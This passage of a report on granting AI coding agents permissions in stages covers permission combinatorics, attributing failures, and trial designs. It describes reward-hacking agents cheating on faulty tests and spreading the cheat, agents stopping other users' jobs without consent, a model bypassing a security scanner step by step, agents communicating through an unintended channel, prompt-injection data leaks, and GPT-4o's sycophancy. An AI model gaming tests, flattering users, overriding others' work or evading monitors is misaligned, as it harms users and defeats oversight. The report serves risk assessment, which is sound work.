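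These tests show that harmful combinations are easy to construct and that models differ greatly in how they handle them. But a company can't use the percentages to predict how often its own agent will cause harm, because the tests were built to find the problem and used models that developers have since replaced.

### Too many combinations to test

If interactions can be this large, a cautious company might want to test every combination, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of permissions.

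| Permissions | Pairs | Triples | All possible sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |

With *n* permissions there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2^*n* sets, because each permission is either in a set or not. Suppose the company wanted each combination to complete 30,000 tasks without a harmful event, enough to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. At 2,000 tasks a day and with no reporting lag, testing ten permissions would take 675 days for the pairs, nearly five years for the triples and about 42 years for all 1,024 sets. Permissions often have several levels, such as no network access, approved sites only and full access. Ten permissions with three levels each have 59,049 combinations.

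A company that grants ten permissions one at a time runs its agent under only eleven of the 1,024 possible sets of permissions. The last set contains all ten, so it includes any dangerous combination. But the company may learn that something is wrong without learning which combination caused it.

In Spera's model, if an agent with all ten permissions cannot reach a forbidden outcome, an agent with fewer cannot reach it either, so one calculation covers all 1,024 sets. If the full set is unsafe, the company can look for the minimal unsafe combinations and avoid granting them. The company can't use this shortcut for rates of harm, because permissions can interact to reduce harm. For example, an agent that may deploy code but not test it could cause more harm than one that may do both.

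The company also has to decide in advance which outcomes to forbid, and it will probably miss some. A sensible compromise is to use known rules to exclude the obviously dangerous combinations of permissions, then devote the limited testing time to the remaining combinations it plans to use.

### When several agents share the work

The same problem appears when permissions belong to different agents. Spera shows that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when its members' permissions, taken together, contain a minimal unsafe combination. Pooling the permissions this way is reasonable if the agents can pass results to each other.

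Suppose the company splits its coding agent in two. One agent reads the web and writes summaries. The other has private data and an outgoing connection. Neither has all three parts of Willison's combination, but if the second reads the first's summaries, they may contain an attacker's instruction. The company also can't assume that agents are separate just because it gave them no way to chat. In July, OpenAI's agents left each other messages through a service intended for installing software.

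A group of agents can cause new problems even if its combined permissions stay the same, because an agent may behave differently after it sees what others have done or when it believes that someone else is responsible.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads. Agents received programming problems that each included one wrong test, which a correct program would always fail. They were told not to write code just to satisfy a particular test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could accept a failed test or report the fault. The 17 experiments covered six models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round of work. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

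When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round. The record marked code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

That comparison could mislead if agents on some problems were more likely both to see a cheat and to commit one. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record and changed one detail at a time. A single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

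Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated. They had learned a method that worked on the test, even if the reviewer had rejected it. A warning from an honest agent was more effective, but mainly if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82% copied one that the record had marked as accepted.

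In a larger test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and no agent's work was labelled. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12%.

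Team size alone did not cause the cheating. With an empty record, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of 159 in teams of 256 did. In the first team experiment, 33% of agents had cheated before seeing any teammate's work, but Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. The same sentence made lone agents cheat too. The cheating also did not carry over to a second problem in the large networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

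Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Every task was also a programming problem with one faulty test. The results still matter to the coding agent's company. Engineers can keep a cheat out of the shared code while they review every change, but once agents can merge code themselves, a cheat that passes the tests becomes accepted work that every other agent can read.

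### Nobody's job, everybody's budget

Cheating spreads because agents see too much of each other's bad work, but a team can also fail because each agent attends only to its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the test data, so the agents had to choose between them.

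On average, the program built by a team of Mythos Preview agents had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the one built by a single Mythos Preview agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. All the agents worked towards the same goals, and nobody had told them to put cost first.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to *diffusion of responsibility*. The manager divided the work into eight modules, and coders often checked only their own. Teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap. The researchers observed the behaviours instead of assigning them, so this doesn't prove that the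 behaviours caused the gap.

Results from a second task weaken the explanation somewhat. When the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, teams again did worse, but the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at 3 points, so a good result on one kind of teamwork is weak evidence about another.

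Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most dependable solution was to have the manager write a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system, and to make one coder responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. The team became safer partly because one agent had wider permissions than before, which is another case where a permission can reduce risk.

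Agents that work for different people have a further problem, since they may share a resource but not a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with up to five models in 77 scenarios, which involved a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. It compared giving each user a separate agent with having one coordinating agent serve everyone.

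In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and their shared budget was too small for all their jobs. Teams whose agents could send messages achieved 30% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5. A coordinator achieved 64% and 32%, respectively. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, depending on the model, while Opus 5 never did. An agent with the budget to itself could have had the same permission to stop jobs without harming another user.

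More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages, compared with 69.5% when agents could send them. In the group orders, the agent that placed the final order had been sent the relevant request in 94% to 99% of runs, but had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. When the researchers reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with about 46% in a plain rerun.

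Most of these failures led to poor results rather than disasters, and a team lead or clearer instructions often fixed them. They matter for staged expansion because they depend on other users' agents, which a trial with one user doesn't include.

### Why a small trial can miss a large group's problems

Paliskara and colleagues found that the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action in the computing scenarios fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. But someone who had tested only teams of four would have seen most agents act, and would have had little reason to expect that typically only one or two of sixteen Sonnet 5 agents would.

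A harm that spreads between agents can reach fewer of them in a small group. Suppose an agent invents a new cheat once in 1,000 tasks. If four agents do one task each, the chance that any of them invents a cheat is 0.4%, and the cheat can spread to at most three others. With 256 agents, the chance is 23%, and the cheat can spread to up to 255 others. The four agents would also reach 23% after 64 rounds of tasks, but each cheat could still spread to at most three others.

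The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the group. 4 agents form 6 pairs, 16 form 120, and 256 form 32,640. Not every pair has to communicate, and Vaid's agents saw only six neighbours each, but a shared code base or message board connects all the agents that use it. Some resources become scarce only when enough agents use them, so a small trial may never produce the conflict that causes harm.

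The rule of three, used to calculate waiting periods, assumes that every task has the same chance of causing harm, but here the chance depends on how many other agents are working. If four agents complete 30,000 tasks without a harmful event, the company has not ruled out a rate above 1 in 10,000 for a group of 256 agents. Running more copies of an agent to finish the wait sooner also changes the system being tested.

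The company should therefore treat adding agents, or opening a new channel between them, as an expansion with its own gate, even if no agent gains a permission. It could still begin with four agents, since a small trial limits the damage and will reveal any fault that a single agent can cause. But even a trial of 256 agents that found no faults would leave much unknown about OpenAI's group of 10,000.

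## Why is it hard to tell which change caused a problem?

When a company learns that something has gone wrong, it has to decide what to undo. *Attribution* means working out which change, or combination of changes, caused an effect. OpenAI has described a case where this was difficult with its model GPT-4o, and Anthropic has described one with Claude Code. Both cases involved changes to a model or a product, not new permissions.

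Both cases are still useful here because a new permission is one more change to a running system, usually made alongside many ordinary ones. In each case the developer made several changes, ran tests that missed the problem, and then received complaints that didn't identify the cause. Problems caused by new permissions may well be harder to trace, because users noticed GPT-4o's new manner within days, whereas a company may have to explain a data leak from a single example.

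### GPT-4o, April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

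The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of users' feedback, better memory and fresher data. OpenAI normally tests such adjustments separately, combines the good ones into one model and then evaluates the result. The combined model generally looked good in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

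Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate the user and prolong the conversation. But OpenAI's release process didn't test for sycophancy, and HH scored better on the measures it did include. OpenAI decided to launch HH and later said this was wrong.

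A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. People tend to like agreeable answers, so the fault itself could raise the scores OpenAI was using to look for faults. Adding more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in those scores.

During training, a model receives scores from several *reward signals*, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's tentative explanation is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but each may have contributed. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

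Three days earlier, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly report that OpenAI's teams found one cause, giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The accounts are compatible if feedback was the largest of several causes. To find out whether feedback alone was enough to cause the problem, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the model with one change left out and compare them, and its account includes no such comparison.

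The rollback doesn't show which change caused the problem either. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, and kept it to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also sycophantic, so some of the problem predated HH, the update that got the blame. Comparing HH with GG would show only how much worse the problem had become.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

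Users of Claude Code began complaining in March 2026 that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Dates | Change | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Avoid very long waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
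| 26 March to 10 April | Clear old reasoning from a session that had been idle for an hour | Make resuming it faster | A bug cleared reasoning on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| 16 to 20 April | Tell the model to keep its messages short | Reduce wordiness | The quality of its code fell |

Only the first two changes overlapped, from 26 March to 7 April. The third began six days after Anthropic had fixed the second. But each change affected different people at different times, so together they looked to users like one broad, inconsistent decline. Someone who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle might have had no trouble in March, while a colleague on the default settings had both problems. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first could not tell the complaints apart from normal variation in feedback.

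People outside the company looked for a cause too. TechRadar reported that Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, found that declining performance on complex work correlated strongly with a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied on 6 April that this change affected only the display. He named two changes that could have reduced reasoning: the new default effort, and a February switch that let the model decide how long to think. He didn't mention the bug that was erasing reasoning, which remained active for another four days. Neither approach could identify a bug that nobody knew about, because Laurenzo had found a change that happened at about the right time and Cherny had listed changes that the team already knew affected reasoning.

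Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug. One, on message queuing, ran only on Anthropic's internal systems. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff couldn't reproduce the problem even when they tested versions meant for the public. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use by employees. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

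The third change added an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic released it on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so users who disliked the result could easily have blamed the model. The instruction had shown no sign of harm in several weeks of internal testing.

During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the standing instructions to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed that the new instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Because the drop also occurred in the older model, the release of a new model could not explain it. Anthropic adds that the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the instructions, which is a reason to test it within the full set as well as by itself.

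Anthropic has since promised soak periods, broader evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that might trade away intelligence. Its ordinary checks had missed faults that emerged in real use, so it wants more time to catch such faults before a change reaches everyone.

Time alone would not have been enough, though. The lower effort setting had been live for 22 days, and complaints were already arriving, when Anthropic released the change that contained the bug. Anthropic tested the wordiness instruction for weeks, but the problem didn't show up in the evaluations it used. Anthropic also plans to have more employees use the exact version customers use, which addresses a different weakness than the soak periods do.

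Other causes may also have contributed. InfoQ (2026) reports that Reddit users pointed to Claude Code's practice of passing some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, which Anthropic's account did not address.

### Why the last permission gets the blame

Even if a company grants permissions one at a time, so that only one thing changes at each step, it can misjudge the effect of each permission because permissions can interact. In the earlier example, there was 1 harmful event per 10,000 tasks before the company granted either permission, 2 after it granted A, and 12 after it also granted B. B appears to add 10 events, but it would have added only 1 if the company had granted it alone.

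The other 9 are the interaction effect. A company that compares each stage with the one before will always attribute this effect to whichever permission it granted second. If the company had granted B first, it would have blamed A.

If the company blamed B and withdrew it, the rate would fall back to 2. But withdrawing A would work equally well, and engineers might find A easier to do without. Blaming only B could also lead the company to refuse B to another agent that will never have A, or to treat A as proven safe and combine it with something else that makes it dangerous.

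An incident at Anthropic in 2025 shows that the latest change can trigger an older fault. On 29 August, complaints about Claude's answers jumped after the company made a routine adjustment to how it distributes requests among servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the underlying fault dated from 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after the adjustment. Reversing the adjustment would have helped most users but left the fault in place.

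Anthropic at first made the opposite mistake and did not connect the complaints with such an ordinary change. This was partly because two other bugs had appeared on 25 and 26 August and the reports were contradictory.

One of those bugs had been hidden since December 2024, when engineers added a workaround for a problem in how the model chose its next word. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault. Anyone who looked only at the latest release would have blamed the new code, although the fault was in an older software component.

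Late reports make the most recent permission look even worse. With a ten-day lag and fourteen-day stages, most reports of incidents in one stage arrive during the next, so an incident caused by A looks as if B caused it. The company can correct for this by sorting incidents by the date they happened, if its logs include that date.

### Changes that nobody counts as changes

A company may grant only one permission in a month and still change its agent dozens of times. An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model instructions, runs its tools and controls what information it receives. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the harnesses of five coding agents and found that they averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. At that pace, between 5 and 62 releases would come out during the 24-day wait calculated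 earlier for the coding agent. Some harnesses also install updates without asking the user.

To separate the harness's effects from the model's, the researchers ran the same model with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, on 50 programming tasks. They found no statistically significant improvement in the share of tasks solved, but later releases used nearly twice as many tool calls and tokens (the units of text users pay for). Changes to the parts that communicate with the model and manage its context were most often associated with worse results. The project's automated checks caught none of the specific declines that the researchers documented. Users who notice such declines usually blame the model.

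With 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 percentage points, so the experiment is more useful for seeing the long-run pattern than for evaluating any one release. Qwen Code also may not be typical. But the method is sound, and it shows why an unchanged model is a poor reason to assume that nothing changed.

Sometimes an investigation finds no main cause. After OpenAI launched a new model for Codex in September 2025, complaints increased. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI had all its employees use the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a program on and off. A dedicated team then spent a week proposing explanations and testing them one by one.

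The team found that some older hardware performed slightly worse. Accuracy also fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, which happened in a growing share of sessions. A separate bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also changed the system over time by connecting Codex to more tools. Tests ruled out recent changes to the instructions and the web search option. The team concluded that the cause was a combination of small problems and shifts in behaviour rather than a single large fault.

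That is plausible, but a team that had missed a large fault would draw the same conclusion. That approach would also have had trouble with Claude Code's bug if one of the experiments hiding it had still been running.

### Running every combination at once

In a *factorial trial*, researchers test two changes together by randomly dividing participants into four groups. For the coding agent, one group of tasks would run with permission A, one with permission B, one with both and one with neither. All four groups would run during the same weeks, so a model update or a quiet holiday would affect them equally, and neither permission would be added after the other.

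Medical researchers often use this design to save effort. They can compare everyone who receives A with everyone who doesn't, and use the same participants to test B. *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently* notes that this works when the two treatments don't interact. If they do, the average can mislead. In the example, A adds 1 harmful event without B and 10 with it, so its average effect, or *main effect*, is 5.5. B's main effect is also 5.5, but neither treatment adds 5.5 events in any group.

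The company therefore needs to estimate the interaction itself, which takes more data. Suppose it divides N tasks evenly among the four groups, and the outcomes of individual tasks have a standard deviation of σ. The average of N/4 tasks has a variance of σ² ÷ (N/4), or 4σ²/N. Call the four averages m₀, m_A, m_B and m_AB. Then:

main effect of A = ½(m_A + m_AB) − ½(m₀ + m_B)

interaction = m_AB − m_A − m_B + m₀

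To find the variance of such a sum, multiply the variance of each average by the square of the number in front of it, then add the results. For the main effect, that number is ½ or −½, and its square is ¼:

variance of the main effect = 4 × ¼ × 4σ²/N = 4σ²/N

For the interaction, the number is 1 or −1, and its square is 1:

variance of the interaction = 4 × 1 × 4σ²/N = 16σ²/N

The standard error, which measures an estimate's uncertainty, is the square root of the estimate's variance. It is 2σ/√N for the main effect and 4σ/√N for the interaction, where N is the number of tasks. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of N, estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect takes four times as many tasks.

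The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, considers it reasonable to assume that an interaction is half as large as the main effect. The estimate then has to be twice as precise again, which takes 16 times the sample needed for the main effect. But if the interaction is twice as large as the main effect, no extra data is needed. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* considers a trial with a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting an interaction of 0.6 takes 664 participants, one of 0.3 takes 2,656 and one of 0.15 takes 10,624.

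The multiplier also depends on the definition of "main effect." Gelman averages A's effect over both conditions, B present and B absent. If the company instead wants A's effect only when B is absent, it estimates that from two of the four groups, and an interaction of equal size requires twice the sample rather than four times.

The permissions that worry a company most have large interactions, which are easier to detect. With the example's rates, the interaction is 9 and the main effect 5.5. For an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs roughly 66,000 tasks, or 33 days at 2,000 a day. The main effect takes 22 days. If the rate with both permissions were 4 instead of 12, the interaction would be 1, and detecting it would take nearly four years. (These are approximate figures and leave out reporting delays.)

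The 33-day trial would also cause harm. About 16,500 tasks would run with both permissions, and at 12 harmful events per 10,000 tasks, they would produce about 20. A company could stop the trial early if harm became obvious, but it would still have to run both permissions together to measure their interaction. In medicine, *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* describes designs in which some patients aren't randomised for every treatment as generally unsuitable for measuring interactions. It also warns that a trial generally can't both save on sample size and test for an interaction. The company has to accept that it will never have a precise rate of harmful events for combinations it has already ruled out as too dangerous.

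Random assignment is harder for agents than for patients because one group's work can affect the other's results. If the company assigned permissions task by task, an agent with both permissions might merge bad code that an agent with neither then reads and copies. Assigning whole projects to groups reduces this problem, but ten projects with thousands of tasks each may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials.

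Comparing a system that has both permissions with one that has neither would reveal that something was wrong, but working out how much each permission contributed takes more data. In simulations of drug combinations, *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments* found that a trial could need eight times the sample to detect both drugs' separate effects when each contributed a substantial share.

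### Holding some users back

A simpler method is to leave part of the system unchanged and compare it with the rest. Software engineers routinely do this when they release a new version to a small group, called a canary, before giving it to everyone. O'Reilly's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from a Google handbook on running large services, treats this as effectively an A/B test, with everyone who hasn't received the change as the control group. Towards the end of a rollout, the company can keep a small group on the old permissions for longer.

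A group held back from the new permission helps separate its effects from those of changes that reach everyone, such as a model update. If harmful events become more frequent in both groups after the update, the new permission is not the only cause. But the comparison doesn't show whether the new permission interacts with permissions that both groups already have. Comparing A with A plus B would still show that B adds 10.

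Withholding the new permission from 10% of tasks requires about 2.8 times as many tasks in total as an even split to reach the same precision, if the two groups have similar variation. An even split gives the most precise comparison but denies the permission to half the engineers.

The company must also prevent other experiments from interfering. *Canary Release*, an article on software deployment, warns that using a canary for an unrelated A/B test could distort the signs of trouble engineers are watching for, and advises running few versions at once. The hidden bug in Claude Code illustrates this danger. Comparing users who received a change with users who didn't also helps only if the company measures the relevant kind of harm, as GPT-4o's A/B test shows.

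### Staggering the start dates

Holding people back indefinitely is often unpopular, and a company may not be able to switch everyone over at once anyway. The *stepped-wedge design* suits both constraints. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* describes a trial in which every group starts without the change, groups receive it at regular intervals in a random order, and the trial ends when all of them have it. If four engineering teams were getting web access, the schedule might look like this, with the teams numbered in the order drawn by lot.

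| Team | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Weeks 5–6 | Weeks 7–8 | Weeks 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | No | Yes |

If web access causes a problem by itself, the problem should appear in each team after that team's start date. A model update in week 5 would affect all four teams at once. If only teams 1 and 2 got worse that week, the update might be interacting with web access. But team 2 also got web access that week, which could explain its decline without the update, so the company should look especially at team 1.

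A hospital system in Wisconsin used this design to introduce software that listens to appointments and drafts doctors' notes. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that introducing the software to everyone at once was impractical. Since the hospitals had to stagger the start anyway, randomizing the order gave them a controlled comparison with little extra effort. Anthropic could do much the same with its gradual rollouts.

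The main weakness is that observations without the change come, on average, from earlier dates than observations with it. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* points out that outcomes may shift over that time for other reasons. In weeks 9 and 10, no team without the change is left for comparison. One solution is to add a group that never gets the change, as researchers did in the psychiatric care study *Time course and heterogeneity of treatment effect*.

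The design is also slow and leaves little data for each comparison. Testing one permission takes ten weeks in this example. If each team's agents do 500 tasks a day, a team completes 7,000 tasks in two weeks. At 2 harmful events per 10,000 tasks, that is an average of 1.4 events, which is too few to compare teams on harm itself. A stepped wedge is better suited to frequent signals, such as blocked calls or code changes that engineers reject.

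### Taking changes away one at a time

Anthropic found the harmful instruction with a *removal test*, or ablation. In this test, engineers start with the full system, remove one part, measure the difference, and put the part back before removing the next. Testing ten permissions this way takes only eleven versions of the system, including the full one.

The different methods give very different answers for A and B, whose combined increase over the background rate is 11.

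| Method | Effect attributed to A | Effect attributed to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A, then B | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Grant B, then A | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Average effects in a factorial trial | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Remove each from the full set | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The last row adds up to more than the total because removing either permission also removes the interaction, so the interaction counts twice. If the sum is well above 11, the permissions are probably dangerous mainly in combination.

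If the effects of removing each permission separately add up to much less than the total effect, that can be a warning too. Suppose an agent could leak data through an outgoing connection or by putting it in the address of a web page. Removing one permission would leave the other route open, so each would look harmless when tested alone, and the company would have to remove both to see the effect. Removing something can also create a problem, as Anthropic found when it took out its old workaround.

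When the company can run removal tests on stored tasks, mistakes harm nobody, but detecting small effects still takes many runs. Suppose a faulty line reduces an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%. For an 80% chance of detecting this, engineers need about 2,900 tasks per version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. Testing each of 20 lines would take around 60,000 runs. The company also needs an evaluation that can detect the problem. Anthropic's original tests showed nothing wrong for weeks, no matter how often staff ran them.

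For a rare harm such as a data leak, comparing rates may be useless because the company has only one case, but it can still trace that case. OpenAI's Tibo reports that an improved feedback command let engineers follow a problematic Codex conversation through OpenAI's systems, down to the hardware that processed it. With logs that detailed, the coding agent's company could find the web page the agent had read, the private file it had opened and the connection it had used. Engineers could then replay the task in a sandbox with fake data, removing one permission at a time. If removing any one of the three permissions stopped the leak, they would know that the leak needed all three.

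A model may behave differently on each replay, so they would have to repeat every version many times. The result would also explain only this leak, and another leak could take a different route through the same permissions.

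## In what order should permissions be granted?

The company can grant its coding agent's four permissions in 24 orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Each order takes the agent through only 5 of the 16 possible sets of permissions, from none to all four. Because each order includes only one of the six possible pairs, the company would have to try at least six orders to observe the agent with every set.

The agent stays safe longest when web access is granted last, because both of the company's minimal unsafe combinations include outside text. One combines it with permission to deploy code, and the other with private data and an outgoing connection. In the 6 of 24 possible orders that leave web access until last, the agent stays safe until the fourth grant. In another 14, including the company's original plan, it has an unsafe set after the third grant. In the remaining 4, this happens after the second.

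No order makes all four permissions safe together, but a good order gives the company more time to learn about the agent, and a chance to stop, before the agent has an unsafe combination of permissions.

### Sequencing rules and where they fail

A company should set up monitoring before it grants an AI system authority, because it can't later recover evidence it never recorded. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. A monitoring tool with a two-megabyte history limit would have missed 48% of the transcript data. OpenAI introduced full monitoring for Astra along with the alignment test it requires before wider internal use.

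Monitoring has its own risks, though. In 16 of the 45 sessions, the raw records contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys, so a company that logs everything may create a new store of secrets. A monitor that judges each action separately can also miss a plan spread over several actions. One of OpenAI's long-running models bypassed a security scanner in steps that each looked acceptable, and OpenAI then started monitoring whole sequences of actions.

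Monitors may also check an agent less as it builds a good record. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) tested how often AI models verified a partner in repeated games. The four most capable models checked a consistently reliable partner about 60% to 85% less often than one with no history. If the company's monitor is a model that remembers the agent's good record, it may check least when the agent has the most permissions.

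Another common rule is to allow reversible actions before irreversible ones, so that early mistakes can be undone. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an email as a draft instead of sending it. In *EvoTrainer* (2026), an agent helps train other models. It diagnoses problems and proposes changes by itself, but a person approves each training run.

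This rule fails when a harmless-looking action makes a harmful one possible. Reading a web page and reading a private file change nothing, so both seem suitable for an early stage, but together they meet two of the three conditions for a data leak. The evidence is also incomplete if an engineer has checked every draft, because the company hasn't seen what happens when a bad one goes out.

A company can widen an agent's tools, tasks, users, budget or freedom from approval, and it's usually better to widen only one at a time. If the company grants web access on the same day as it doubles the number of engineers using the agent, it will struggle to tell which change caused a new problem. But these are hard to separate. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that an agent moving from testing code to publishing it can do more damage even if its model, tools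 and settings stay the same.

Some permission changes aren't clearly a step up or down. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats one set of powers as wider than another only if it is at least as permissive in every dimension. By this definition, an agent that gets a larger budget but loses a tool has neither wider nor narrower authority. The company may need new evidence for such a change, even if it sees it as a compromise.

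During a wait, the company should change nothing else. It will have to make exceptions, since an urgent security fix can't wait 26 days. Suppliers can also change things without telling anyone. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The cause may have been an unannounced change in the supplier's infrastructure or ordinary variation between runs. The company could run the same few tasks every day to notice changes it didn't make.

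Finally, a permission that completes a minimal unsafe combination should come last or replace another permission. Putting it last only postpones the danger, and by then people may be impatient to finish. Replacement is safer. The coding agent has three sets to which the company can add nothing without making them unsafe:

- private data, an outgoing connection and permission to deploy code;
- private data and outside text;
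- outside text and an outgoing connection.

The company could give the agent each of these sets of permissions in a separate session. That works only if the agent can't carry an attacker's instruction from one session to the next in its notes or memory.

### When to grant several permissions at once

The main argument for granting one permission at a time is that the company knows which step to undo if harm increases. It still doesn't know whether the new permission caused the harm alone or by interacting with an older one. Granting permissions separately also takes longer, and the agent may have to operate with intermediate combinations of permissions that are worse than the final one.

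Suppose the company wants the agent to deploy code, run tests before deploying and undo its own bad deployments. In this invented example, the agent causes 8 harmful events per 10,000 tasks if it can only deploy code, and 3 if it has all three permissions. Over a 26-day stage of 52,000 tasks, that is about 42 harmful events compared with about 16, so the company should grant the three permissions together.

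Granting permissions as a bundle makes sense if the agent needs all of them for the same job and the company has tested them together. Convenience alone isn't enough, because some combinations, such as web access and permission to deploy code, are unsafe.

If a combination of permissions could complete an unsafe set, or if a single failure would be irreversible, the company should test that combination in a sandbox first. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for studying AI agents that improve other AI systems, shows how to set this up. Researchers can grant or revoke a whole service, restrict individual settings, and switch internet access on or off, and the environment checks these permissions on every call. This lets them study one component alone or several together without rebuilding anything.

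With a similar environment, the company could run its agent under all 16 sets in parallel, using fake data and web pages that contain malicious instructions. Running 2,000 tasks under each set would take 32,000 tasks in total. But 2,000 tasks without an incident would rule out only incident rates above about 1 in 670, so these tests are better for finding attacks that often succeed than for measuring rare accidents.

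### A schedule for the coding agent

The schedule below uses the 26-day wait calculated earlier, which assumes that no harmful events occur and that monitoring would eventually catch any that did.

| From day | New permission | Limits | Why at this point |
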